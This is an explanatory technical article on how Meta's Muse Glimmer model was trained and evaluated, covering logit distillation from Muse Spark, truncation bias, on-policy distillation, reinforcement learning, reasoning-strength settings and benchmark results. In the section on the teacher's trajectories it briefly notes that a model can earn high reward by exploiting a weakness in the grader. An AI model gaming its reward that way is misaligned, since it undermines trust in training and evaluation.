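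Although Meta lists only text and images as inputs, the model can process video as a series of frames, without the sound. Meta did not optimize the model for video and reports no video scores. The standard software takes two frames per second up to a maximum of 96, which covers 48 seconds. It spreads the 96 frames evenly across longer clips, so a ten-minute video gets about one frame every six seconds, and the model misses anything that happens between frames. The software also inserts the time as text before the frames, so the model can say when something happened. vLLM supports video input as well.

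### Scores on charts, documents and screens

Meta reports five main tests that involve images. For the scores below, Muse Glimmer ran at "high", the second highest of four settings for how long it reasons, and the other two models ran with reasoning switched on.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning | 78.8 | 77.7 | 78.4 | Meta; Qwen's score from Alibaba |
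| MMMU-Pro | 74 | 73 | 75 | Artificial Analysis |
| OmniDocBench v1.5 | 75.8 | 72.5 | 77.8 | Meta |
| ScreenSpot Pro | 75.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 | Meta |
| OSWorld-Verified | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 | Meta |

CharXiv Reasoning has 1,000 questions about charts from scientific papers. Many of the questions require calculations or comparisons of trends. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges whether each answer matches the correct one. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 college-level multiple-choice questions about diagrams, medical scans and other images. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, provided the MMMU-Pro scores. The three models score within two points of each other on both tests. On tests of this size, the choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of error of at least two points, so neither test shows a clear winner.

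OmniDocBench measures how accurately a model converts 1,355 document pages, including financial reports, slides and handwritten notes, into structured text. The standard score has separate parts for text, tables and formulas, but Meta counted formulas as text. It graded them by edit distance, the number of characters that would have to change to match the reference, so a correct formula in different notation can lose points. Meta also used a simpler way of matching each part of the output to the reference. All three models went through the same procedure, so their scores are comparable with each other but not with OmniDocBench scores published elsewhere.

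ScreenSpot Pro tests whether a model can find a described item, such as a particular toolbar icon, in 1,581 high-resolution screenshots of professional software. An answer is correct if the chosen point falls inside the item's box. Meta gave the models a cropping tool to make up for detail lost when the software shrinks large screenshots. The model first picks a point on the full screenshot, then sees an enlarged view of the area with a grid over it and corrects its choice. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds and start again from the full screenshot up to three times. Meta's scores include this help, and the models would probably do worse with a single unaided guess.

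### Completing tasks on a desktop

OSWorld-Verified comes closest to real computer use. The agent controls a full Ubuntu Linux desktop and has to finish tasks that can involve several programs. Meta used 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need Google Drive. The agent sees only 1920 × 1080 pixel screenshots and can only click, type, scroll and press keys, with no access to a command line. It has up to 200 steps, each of which can combine several actions. A program then checks the machine's final state and gives a score from 0 to 1. Meta averaged the scores from four attempts at each task.

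Muse Glimmer scored 65.9, almost ten points behind Qwen3.6-27B and seven ahead of Gemma4-31B. The comparison with Qwen is fairer because both models used the same set of actions, which Anthropic designed for its Claude models. Gemma used a different set, from Google, which could explain some of its lower score.

The order of the models on OSWorld is surprising given their ScreenSpot Pro scores, where less than one point separates all three and Gemma is slightly ahead of Muse Glimmer. But in ScreenSpot Pro, the model receives a description of the item to find, while in OSWorld it has to decide for itself what to click next, notice when a click has had no effect, and recognize when the task is finished.

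Muse Glimmer's scores at different reasoning settings support this explanation. From the lowest setting to the highest, its OSWorld score rises from 58.7 to 69.7, while its ScreenSpot Pro score barely changes, from 75.1 to 75.7. Longer reasoning therefore helps it complete tasks without making it noticeably better at finding buttons. Its OSWorld score dips from 66.6 at "medium" to 65.9 at "high", and even at the highest setting it is about six points below Qwen's.

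Small differences in accuracy per step also add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97.9 percent of the time would finish 65 percent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98.6 percent of the time would finish 75 percent. This is only an illustration, since real agents can often undo a wrong click.

Qwen may be more reliable at each step because of differences in training, though this is conjecture. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes simulated environments made up of email, calendars, documents, messaging and command-line tools, and its description of them mentions no practice with a mouse on a desktop. Muse Glimmer beats Qwen on several tests in which agents call tools through text, which fits this explanation. But other parts of Muse Glimmer's training may have included screen control, and Meta offered no information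 about Alibaba's training data.

Alternatively, the cropping tool may hide a real difference in how precisely the models locate items on a screen. With ten rounds to correct a first guess, a less precise model can catch up on ScreenSpot Pro, whereas Meta describes no such tool for OSWorld. Running ScreenSpot Pro without cropping would test this explanation. A record of where each model's failed OSWorld attempts went wrong would help separate errors in locating items from errors in planning. Meta has published neither ScreenSpot Pro scores without cropping nor such a record.

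## Pre-training on the teacher's predictions

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The model works through an enormous amount of text, predicting each next token, and picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason along the way. Most models learn only from the text itself. For most of its pre-training, Muse Glimmer instead learned to match the probabilities that Muse Spark had given to the possible next tokens. This method is logit distillation. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token, and the model turns its logits *x* into probabilities with the formula

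*p*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### What the probabilities add

Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens and a training text contains the sentence "The meeting is on Thursday". The table shows what a teacher and a half-trained student might predict after "The meeting is on", and how training would change the student's logits.

| Possible next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the text | Push from the teacher |
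|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Thursday | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| Zoom | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| hold | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| fire | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the student gave to the token that came next. Here the student gave "Thursday" a probability of 0.20, so the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. To reduce it, training changes each logit in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. The target is 1 for "Thursday" and 0 for everything else, so training pushes the logit for "Tuesday" down strongly, although "Tuesday" was the more likely word.

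In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole distribution *t*. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution *p* is from it:

KL(*t* ‖ *p*) = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ ln(*t*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

For the numbers in the table, this comes to 0.109, and it would be zero only if the student matched the teacher exactly. The pushes are smaller than those from the text, and each one moves the student towards the teacher's estimate, so "Tuesday" now goes up.

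With enough text, ordinary training would produce similar probabilities, because the updates from many similar sentences average out. But it would need about 1,000 such sentences to estimate the 12 percent share of "Zoom" to within roughly one percentage point, whereas the teacher supplies an estimate for each sentence.

That estimate can be wrong, and a student that copies it copies the error. But the probabilities seem to help even when the teacher is no stronger than the student. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using a teacher of the same size that had trained on the same amount of text and differed only in its random seed. The student scored 1.5 percent higher on a set of 15 tests than the same model trained without a teacher. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.5 percent lower on unfamiliar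 kinds of text.

### Saving Muse Spark's predictions

A teacher normally has to process every training text before a student can learn from its predictions, which takes a lot of compute when the teacher is much larger. Meta avoided this extra work by saving the next-token predictions that Muse Spark was already making during its own pre-training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* calls this co-distillation.

Saving all the probabilities would have taken too much storage. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's older Llama 3. The same calculation gives about 200 petabytes for Muse Glimmer's larger vocabulary. Meta kept only the 256 highest logits at each position. At four bytes per entry, these would take about one petabyte per trillion tokens.

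The saved predictions apply only to the exact text that Muse Spark processed, so the student has to train on that text too. This is consistent with Meta's launch announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, which describes the student's data mix as similar to the teacher's. The overlap also helps because a teacher gives better guidance on familiar material. When Anshumann and colleagues used a Llama 3 model as the teacher on a dataset it had not been adapted to, the student's loss improved only from 2.99 to 2.98. After they trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of that data, the student's loss reached 2.96.

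Even the order of documents affects distillation, because training software usually packs several documents into one long sequence, and a model's predictions can depend on everything earlier in the sequence. In runs by Anshumann and colleagues, the student got only 79 percent of the usual gain from distillation when it saw the documents in a different order from the teacher. Longer sequences raised this to 90 percent, and using the same order for both models restored the full gain.

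Predictions saved early in the teacher's training are less useful because the teacher has learned little by then. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a teacher with 8 billion parameters improved the student's test scores by 0.9 percent when the teacher had trained on 10 billion tokens, and by 3.9 percent when it had trained on 80 billion. Muse Spark probably passed the equivalent stage early in a much longer training run. Meta could also have skipped the early predictions or shown them to the student in a different order, but it has not described how it used them.

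### The bias from the missing tail

Cutting off the less likely tokens, known as the tail, introduces an error that more training doesn't remove. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the teacher's list is cut short but the student still assigns probabilities to the full vocabulary. The student's logits don't need to be stored, so there is no reason to shorten them. The loss then treats the teacher's probability as zero for each of the thousands of tokens missing from its list.

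Suppose Meta had kept only the top two tokens in the five-token example. Their probabilities add up to *S* = 0.80. Anshumann and colleagues prove that the push on each logit is then *t*ᵢ − *S* × *p*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is zero for every missing token. The next table shows the result for a student that matches the teacher perfectly.

| Token | Teacher and student | Kept by the cut | Push | Where the student ends up |
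|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.100 | 0.625 |
| Thursday | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.060 | 0.375 |
| Zoom | 0.12 | – | −0.096 | 0 |
| hold | 0.06 | – | −0.048 | 0 |
| fire | 0.02 | – | −0.016 | 0 |

Training should not change a student that already matches the teacher. Instead, it moves the student's predictions away from the teacher's until the missing 0.20 of probability is divided between the two remaining tokens. The student becomes overconfident about common continuations and treats rare ones as impossible. For an agent, a rare continuation might be an unusual surname or file name.

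With 256 tokens, the cut removes much less probability, but some bias remains. Anshumann and colleagues measured this bias by training 300-million-parameter students with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. In their results below, the loss is the error in predicting text, and the calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| What the student learned from | Loss | Calibration error |
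|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Top 50, remainder spread evenly | 2.85 | 0.4% |
| Top 50, remainder in one "ghost token" | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| Top 50, remainder given to the correct token | 2.76 | 1.3% |
| Random sample, about 12 tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| All the teacher's probabilities | 2.75 | 0.7% |

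A student trained on a very short list does worse than one trained without a teacher. In the 300-token row, which is closest to Meta's setting, the student got about three quarters of the gain from full distillation. That share could be different for Muse Glimmer, because Meta's vocabulary is twice as large as the one in this experiment and its models are far bigger. In a longer run, a 3-billion-parameter student trained with the top-50 method was worse at predicting text than one trained without a teacher (a loss of 2.40 against 2.37) but scored higher on language tests (57.1 against 55.6). The bias therefore doesn't cancel all the benefits of distillation.

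#### Other ways to correct it

Four of the rows show possible corrections. Spreading the missing probability evenly makes the student's confidence more accurate but wrongly teaches it that all rare tokens are equally likely. A ghost token, an imaginary extra token that holds all the missing probability, works better. With it, the student in the example learns that "Zoom", "hold" and "fire" share 0.20 but not how to divide it. Liquid AI used a closely related method for its small LFM2 models, keeping 32 tokens per position, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025).

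Giving the remainder to the correct token adds information from the text to the target. If the sentence continues with "Zoom", the target becomes 0.50 for "Tuesday", 0.30 for "Thursday" and 0.20 for "Zoom".

Anshumann and colleagues favour random sampling. They draw 50 tokens per position from the teacher's distribution and use the counts as the target. "Zoom" would come up in about six of 50 draws and "fire" in about one. Any single target is imprecise, but even rare tokens appear, on average, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so the errors average out over many positions. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, the student matched one trained with full distillation.

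### The switch to cross-entropy

Meta used a simpler correction, training Muse Glimmer on KL divergence alone for the first 95 percent of pre-training and on cross-entropy alone for the last 5 percent. *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives truncation bias as the reason for this schedule and cites Anshumann and colleagues.

The example shows why this can work. Suppose the student has reached the biased probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and that real sentences follow the teacher's original distribution. Of 100 sentences that begin "The meeting is on", 12 continue with "Zoom". Averaged over the 100 sentences, the push is +0.12 for "Zoom" and −0.125 for "Tuesday", so the student gradually returns to the right values. Real text works like a random sample with one draw per position, which is imprecise, as in the first table, but does not leave out the tail.

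The last 5 percent of training could still be about 825 billion tokens, if Meta trained the final model at the 550 tokens per parameter it planned for the dense test series. That is more than 27 tokens per parameter, above the common guideline for training a whole model. Meta has published no measurements from before and after the switch, so it is unknown how much of the bias the switch removed.

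Earlier recipes combined the two losses. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick on both the probabilities from a larger teacher model, Behemoth, and the real next token, and adjusted the weight on each during training. *ALRA* (2026) describes another schedule, which raises the weight on distillation over the first 10 percent of training and lowers it again in the last 1 percent.

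Lu and Liu found that pure distillation was generally worse than a mixed loss, but the best mixture depended on the teacher. Students of weak teachers did best when distillation made up only 20 percent of the loss, although two of the strongest teachers produced the highest test scores with distillation alone. Muse Spark is a strong teacher, so Meta's choice of pure distillation is plausible, but Meta's report doesn't compare it with a mixed loss.

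### Averaging the last checkpoints

Towards the end of training, a model's parameters keep moving slightly because each step uses a different batch of text. Averaging several saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, cancels some of this movement. If a parameter has the values 0.52, 0.47, 0.51 and 0.50 in four checkpoints, the averaged model uses 0.50. The averaged model is the same size as each checkpoint, so running it takes no extra compute.

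Meta saved a checkpoint every 200 steps during the cross-entropy phase, 84 in all. It tried plain averages and two kinds of weighted average, varying the number of checkpoints and the gap between them. The type of average made little difference. The final recipe takes a plain average of the last checkpoint and three earlier ones, 600 steps apart. This is slightly odd because the team also reports that gaps of 200 steps consistently beat wider ones, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

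The averaged model had lower perplexity than the last checkpoint on every text collection Meta tested. The gains were larger on some, such as machine-learning papers and multilingual documents, but Meta gives no figures.

The checkpoint count also roughly indicates how long pre-training lasted. Eighty-four checkpoints at intervals of 200 steps cover 16,800 steps. If that is 5 percent of pre-training, the whole stage had about 336,000 steps. The four averaged checkpoints span only the last 1,800 steps, so all four come from well after the switch to cross-entropy.

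### Two phases of mid-training

The averaged model then went through mid-training, a shorter stage that prepares a model for the skills it will practise in post-training. In the first phase, Meta mixed ordinary text with material from specific fields and synthetic data, including written-out reasoning and worked solutions to problems.

Training on new material can make a model forget what it already knows, so Meta lowered the learning rate below its pre-training peak. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. Meta accepted slightly worse predictions on ordinary text in return for better ones on the synthetic data. *Muse Glimmer 30B* does not specify whether this phase used the teacher's logits.

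The second phase extended the context window from 32K to 128K tokens and added recordings of agents using tools, some of them from Meta's own synthetic-data pipeline. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, which is a common reason for leaving it until late in training.

Here Meta used cross-entropy alone. The team explains that long texts and agent recordings differ so much from the earlier data that the teacher's logits become less reliable. Anshumann and colleagues' result supports this, since the unadapted teacher's predictions on an unfamiliar dataset were almost no help. Using the teacher's predictions would also have required Meta to run Muse Spark again on every new recording, because its saved logits cover only its own pre-training text. Meta uses Muse Spark as a teacher again in post-training, where it grades text that Muse Glimmer generates.

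### The tokenizer and the training data

This form of logit distillation requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, because the teacher's score for token number 5,000 is useful only if that number refers to the same token in the student. Muse Glimmer uses the Llama 4 tokenizer, and Muse Spark presumably uses the same one or a compatible one.

The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th" and later "the". Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Meta's sample was 35 percent code, 35 percent multilingual text, 15 percent mathematics and 15 percent English. The merging produced a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and Meta reserved another 2,048 for special purposes such as marking images, reasoning and tool calls.

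Because the tokenizer was built from a sample with a large share of code and non-English text, it should encode both in fewer tokens, which saves time and space in the context window. Those percentages describe only the tokenizer sample. The proportions in Muse Glimmer's training data are not public.

The pre-training data includes web pages, code, scientific and mathematical material, text in many languages, and images. Meta filtered it with fixed rules and quality classifiers, and removed duplicates. It also removed material that overlapped with benchmarks, to keep the model from memorising answers. Meta says its own staff and outside vendors helped to select and improve the data.

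The data ends on 4 January 2026, about three months before Meta announced Muse Spark and seven before it released Muse Glimmer. The model depends on its user or on tools such as web search for any later information. When working offline, it might write code for an outdated version of a program.

### How much distillation contributed

Meta has not disclosed the total number of training tokens or the amount of computation. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the text and image data, and the methods for collecting and labelling it, as "undisclosed". Meta's planned rate implies roughly 16.5 trillion tokens. If Meta used that many, pre-training the student took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. This estimate excludes Muse Spark's own training.

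The more important gap is the lack of an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. *Muse Glimmer 30B* presents the model as a demonstration of what distillation from a leading model can achieve, but good data or long training could account for part of the result. To isolate the teacher's effect, Meta would have to train the same 30-billion-parameter design on the same text without the teacher and compare the two models. Even a comparison between smaller models would help.

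Other researchers' experiments suggest a modest gain. In Lu and Liu's tests, training with a teacher raised average test scores by at most 4.3 percent over training without one. A stronger teacher did not always help more. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student produced the 4.3 percent gain, while one almost five times as large produced a gain of only 2.8 percent. If Muse Spark is similar in size to Muse Spark Open, it is about 27 times as large as Muse Glimmer, well outside the range they tested.

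Muse Glimmer also trained for much longer than the students in these experiments, and long training may shrink the advantage of having a teacher. Anshumann and colleagues came closest to Meta's planned rate, training one student on about 330 tokens per parameter. By the end, students with and without a teacher had the same loss in predicting text, 2.48, but the distilled student still scored higher on language tests, 46.2 versus 45.0.

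## Post-training and adjustable reasoning

After mid-training, Muse Glimmer could continue almost any text, including a log of tool calls, but it did not reliably do what a user asked. Meta addressed this in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, on-policy distillation from Muse Spark, and reinforcement learning. In the last stage, Meta also trained the setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

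### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on finished conversations, again by predicting each next token. But only the assistant's side counts towards the loss, so the model learns to write replies rather than imitate users. A sample record in *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives the system instructions and the user's message a weight of 0, and the assistant's reasoning and tool call a weight of 1.

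The examples, some human-made and some synthetic, cover reasoning, coding, mathematics, general instructions and tool use. Meta trained the model on each dataset only about once, partly to "maintain entropy". Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model that sees the same examples many times becomes almost certain of one continuation, so its attempts at a task come out alike. This would make reinforcement learning less effective, because it relies on comparing different attempts.

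### Trajectories from the teacher's own training

Meta also collected trajectories, which are full records of attempts at tasks, from several of Muse Spark's own reinforcement-learning runs. Software had already scored each attempt with a reward during those runs. Meta picked a range of checkpoints from each run and kept the attempts whose reward exceeded a threshold. It favoured later checkpoints because the teacher was more skilled by then. A task could appear more than once if the attempts differed or came from different checkpoints, so the student could learn several ways to solve it.

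Meta then converted the attempts to a common format and cleaned them. It removed rewards and grader output, which never appear in normal use and which the model might otherwise learn to write. It also discarded every attempt that revealed the teacher's identity, because a student trained on those might introduce itself as Muse Spark. A final check rejected malformed conversations and invalid tool calls.

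Meta has not published the threshold or the number of trajectories. A high reward doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because the model can reach the right answer by luck or by exploiting a weakness in the grader.

### Why copying the teacher does not teach recovery

Suppose the meeting agent reads in an email that Priya is free on Tuesday, but requests Thursday's free hours from the calendar by mistake. In the teacher's examples, the requested day nearly always matched the email, so the next step after receiving the free hours was to book a meeting. If the agent is a student model that has only copied those examples, it books Thursday. It should request Tuesday's hours instead, but the examples contain few such corrections because the teacher rarely made this mistake.

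A simple calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose an agent goes off course in 2 percent of steps, and once off course it has a probability *r* of getting back at each step. Over a long task, the share of steps it spends off course approaches

0.02 / (0.02 + *r*)

Raising *r* from 5 to 50 percent cuts the share of time the agent is off course from 29 to 4 percent, even though it makes new mistakes just as often.

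*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar effect with a 125-million-parameter student and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. With ordinary distillation, the extra error caused by the student continuing its own text kept growing as the text got longer, while with on-policy training it was much lower and stopped accumulating after about 150 tokens. An agent session can be hundreds of times longer, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for the size of the benefit to Muse Glimmer.

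### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation gives the student practice on its own mistakes. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing what to do next, and "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the student's current policy. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, adapted the idea from imitation learning, where robots had long trained this way. For Muse Glimmer, the procedure has four steps:

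1. Muse Glimmer writes an attempt at a task.
2. Muse Spark processes the attempt and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at each position, given everything the student has written so far, including any mistakes.
3. The training software compares the two models' probabilities and adjusts Muse Glimmer's parameters to bring them closer together.
4. The updated student writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

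The teacher only has to process a finished attempt, and it can process all the tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

In a common form of the method, training minimises the average, over many prompts and student attempts, of

Σₙ KL(*p*ₙ ‖ *t*ₙ)

where *p*ₙ and *t*ₙ are the student's and the teacher's distributions at position *n*. Many implementations save computation by scoring only the token that the student actually wrote, using ln(*t*/*p*). The table shows invented scores for the calendar mistake.

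| Token the student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday", in the calendar request | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| "Book", after Thursday's hours arrive | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| "Wait", at the same point in another attempt | 0.05 | 0.70 | +2.64 |

The negative scores make the wrong request and the hasty booking less likely. The positive score makes the student more likely to stop and reconsider, which it would seldom have learned from the teacher's own text.

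#### The direction of the comparison

Pre-training used KL(*t* ‖ *p*), known as forward KL, while the formula above reverses the two distributions. The order matters when a small student cannot match its teacher exactly. In the next example, the teacher assigns equal probability to email and chat as ways to reach Priya.

| | Email | Chat | Fax | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
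| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad student | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, which covers both good options but would send a fax a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the narrow student, which nearly always picks one good option. Gu and colleagues chose reverse KL for this reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. For general instructions, reverse KL worked much better, though it made answers less varied.

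*Muse Glimmer 30B* does not specify which comparison Meta used. A possible hint appears in one of its chart-reading demonstrations, where Muse Glimmer describes graphs from a distillation run. The graphs show how much probability the student gives to tokens outside its own top choices. This share grew more than fivefold, to 0.22 percent, without a correction called "tail pinning", which held it down. This could happen if the loss covers only the student's most likely tokens, because nothing then limits the rest. But the team doesn't identify the run as Muse Glimmer's.

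### When the method helps and when it fails

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on students of 77 to 800 million parameters, with a teacher of about 3 billion. On average, on-policy training improved the students' summaries 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation did, their translations 1.7 times as much and their arithmetic 1.9 times as much. For summaries, a student trained on 5 percent of the articles, without any human-written summaries, beat one trained by ordinary distillation on the full set.

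Later studies found that distillation can fail even with a strong teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that success requires the two models to reason in similar ways and the teacher to have skills the student has not already learned. The paper compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The teacher whose likely next tokens initially overlapped more with the student's produced the better student, and that student stayed ahead even after the overlap became similar for both teachers.

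Another of their experiments used a student that had already improved through reinforcement learning. Distilling from a copy of itself saved before that training erased almost all the gains. A larger teacher from the same family had almost the same effect, even though it scored slightly higher than the student. On-policy distillation can therefore overwrite skills as well as add them. This is one argument for Meta's order, which puts reinforcement learning last, so that no later round of distillation pulls the student back towards its teacher.

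#### Tokens the student almost never writes

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain one cause of failure. When training scores only the tokens the student writes, an update changes a token's probability roughly in proportion to

score × *p*(1 − *p*)²

In the calendar example, "Wait" had a probability of 0.05. At 0.001, its score would have been higher, but the update would have been about 18 times smaller, and the student would have written "Wait" at that point only once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 20. The teacher therefore has little chance to encourage words the student almost never writes, although it can still discourage those the student does write.

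This can even stop a model from finishing its answers. In one pairing that Zhang and colleagues studied, the teacher gave almost no probability to the token the student used to end its text. Training suppressed that token without teaching the student the teacher's preferred alternative, and answers became long and repetitive. The two models still agreed closely on each next token, because both predict more repetition once a text starts repeating. Gu and colleagues had seen the same weakness in small students, which produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. They reduced the problem by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's during text generation.

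Zhang and colleagues instead switched to forward KL wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. This raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 in coding. Li and colleagues fixed failing runs by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text before distillation.

Two other studies also point to the initial gap between student and teacher. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs that stalled while the two still differed substantially. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports that when the models start far apart, reusing attempts sampled once from the untrained student works better than sampling fresh ones.

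#### What this means for Muse Glimmer

Meta's recipe avoids several of these problems. Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark's predictions in pre-training and apparently from its trajectories in fine-tuning, so the two models probably reasoned similarly before on-policy distillation began. Muse Spark had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which should have given it skills that Muse Glimmer lacked.

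Long tasks are a greater concern. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's feedback became less reliable later in an attempt, and they questioned whether the method would scale to long agent tasks. Meta has not disclosed the length of the attempts it used for distillation.

The Muse Glimmer team reports that the stage "consistently improves" the results of later reinforcement learning, compared with starting it directly after fine-tuning. The claim is plausible, but the team gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement is. The team also does not say whether both versions received the same total computation.

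### Reinforcement learning with several rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Meta combined several sources of reward. Reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences, can score open-ended replies. Verifiers check answers that are clearly right or wrong, such as the solution to a math problem. For agent tasks, the reward depends on whether the task was completed correctly, for example whether a meeting appears in the calendar at the right time. Meta also rewarded careful handling of private data and resistance to malicious instructions.

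The reward usually applies to a whole attempt, so the model gets far less information than it would from a teacher that scores every token. But it can discover solutions the teacher would not have chosen.

This difference may explain why distillation helps the later stage. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task and training compares their rewards. If all 16 fail, the model has no better attempt to learn from. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has only a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance. Distillation can raise the success rate on a hard task enough for reinforcement learning to work.

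The stages may also have overlapped, because one passage in *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes Meta using distillation "together with reinforcement learning". Agarwal and colleagues showed that a single objective can combine the two:

(1 − *α*) × reward − *α* × divergence from the teacher

In the summarisation test, the reward measured factual consistency. A higher *α* made the student's summaries more like human ones but reduced the gain in consistency.

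### How Meta trained the reasoning strengths

Muse Glimmer has four reasoning strengths: low, medium, high and xhigh. Meta trained them during reinforcement learning by dividing the attempts at each prompt into subgroups, one for each strength. Each subgroup had its own length penalty, which reduced the reward for long answers.

Meta has not published the formula. In a hypothetical version, a correct answer might earn 1 point, with a penalty per 1,000 tokens of 0.2 points at low strength and 0.02 points at high strength.

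| Way of answering | Chance of being correct | Average reward at low | Average reward at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 70% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 3,000 tokens | 95% | 0.35 | 0.89 |

At low strength, the short answer receives a higher reward on average despite its extra mistakes, while the long answer receives a higher reward at high strength. Because the prompt states the strength, one set of parameters can learn both behaviors.

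The team found no loss of performance at the higher strengths from training on all four, and the mixture helped keep the reasoning from becoming too long. But it left fewer high-strength attempts in each training step. According to the team, these attempts are the main source of new skills, which then spread to the lower strengths. Meta therefore sent some prompts only to the higher strengths and the rest to all four. It has not disclosed the proportions.

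#### Choosing a strength

Users set the reasoning strength with one line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning strength: low". The default is high, and Meta intends xhigh for offline work and evaluations, where waiting matters less.

Users can't switch reasoning off. According to Meta's model card on Hugging Face, the chat template, which formats each conversation for the model, always opens a space for reasoning and ignores the usual "off" options. Developers can instead set a hard limit on reasoning tokens. Some early copies of the compressed files had a faulty template that could leave "high" in the prompt alongside the user's chosen reasoning level, so Meta advises people who downloaded those copies to download the files again.

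Long reasoning also makes a request more likely to run out of context and return no answer. Across 15 benchmarks, the uncompressed model's responses averaged about 11,000 tokens, a third of the context that Meta's sample command gives each request, and hard problems can need far more.

### What extra thinking buys

Meta's scores at the four strengths show large gains on some tests and almost none on others.

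| Test | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.7 | 89.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | 36.2 | 55.8 | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 34.6 | 58.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 67.4 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 68.4 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| MCPAtlas (use of many tools) | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
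| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |

The gains are largest on self-contained problems that the model has to solve by reasoning alone. On AIME, a set of 30 questions, raising the reasoning strength from low to high increases the average from about 21 correct answers to 28. Most of the improvement on the first three tests comes between low and medium.

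Raising the reasoning setting from high to xhigh adds little and sometimes lowers the score. The AIME score drops by 1.7 points, which is only half a question. The score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, falls from 43.6 to 39.2, although with 288 problems some of that could be chance. But the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rises from 51.7 to 54.3.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* gives the cost in tokens for each strength on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages.

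| Strength | Score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 76.9 | 557 |
| Medium | 79.3 | 1,180 |
| High | 80.1 | 2,453 |
| Xhigh | 80.0 | 3,397 |

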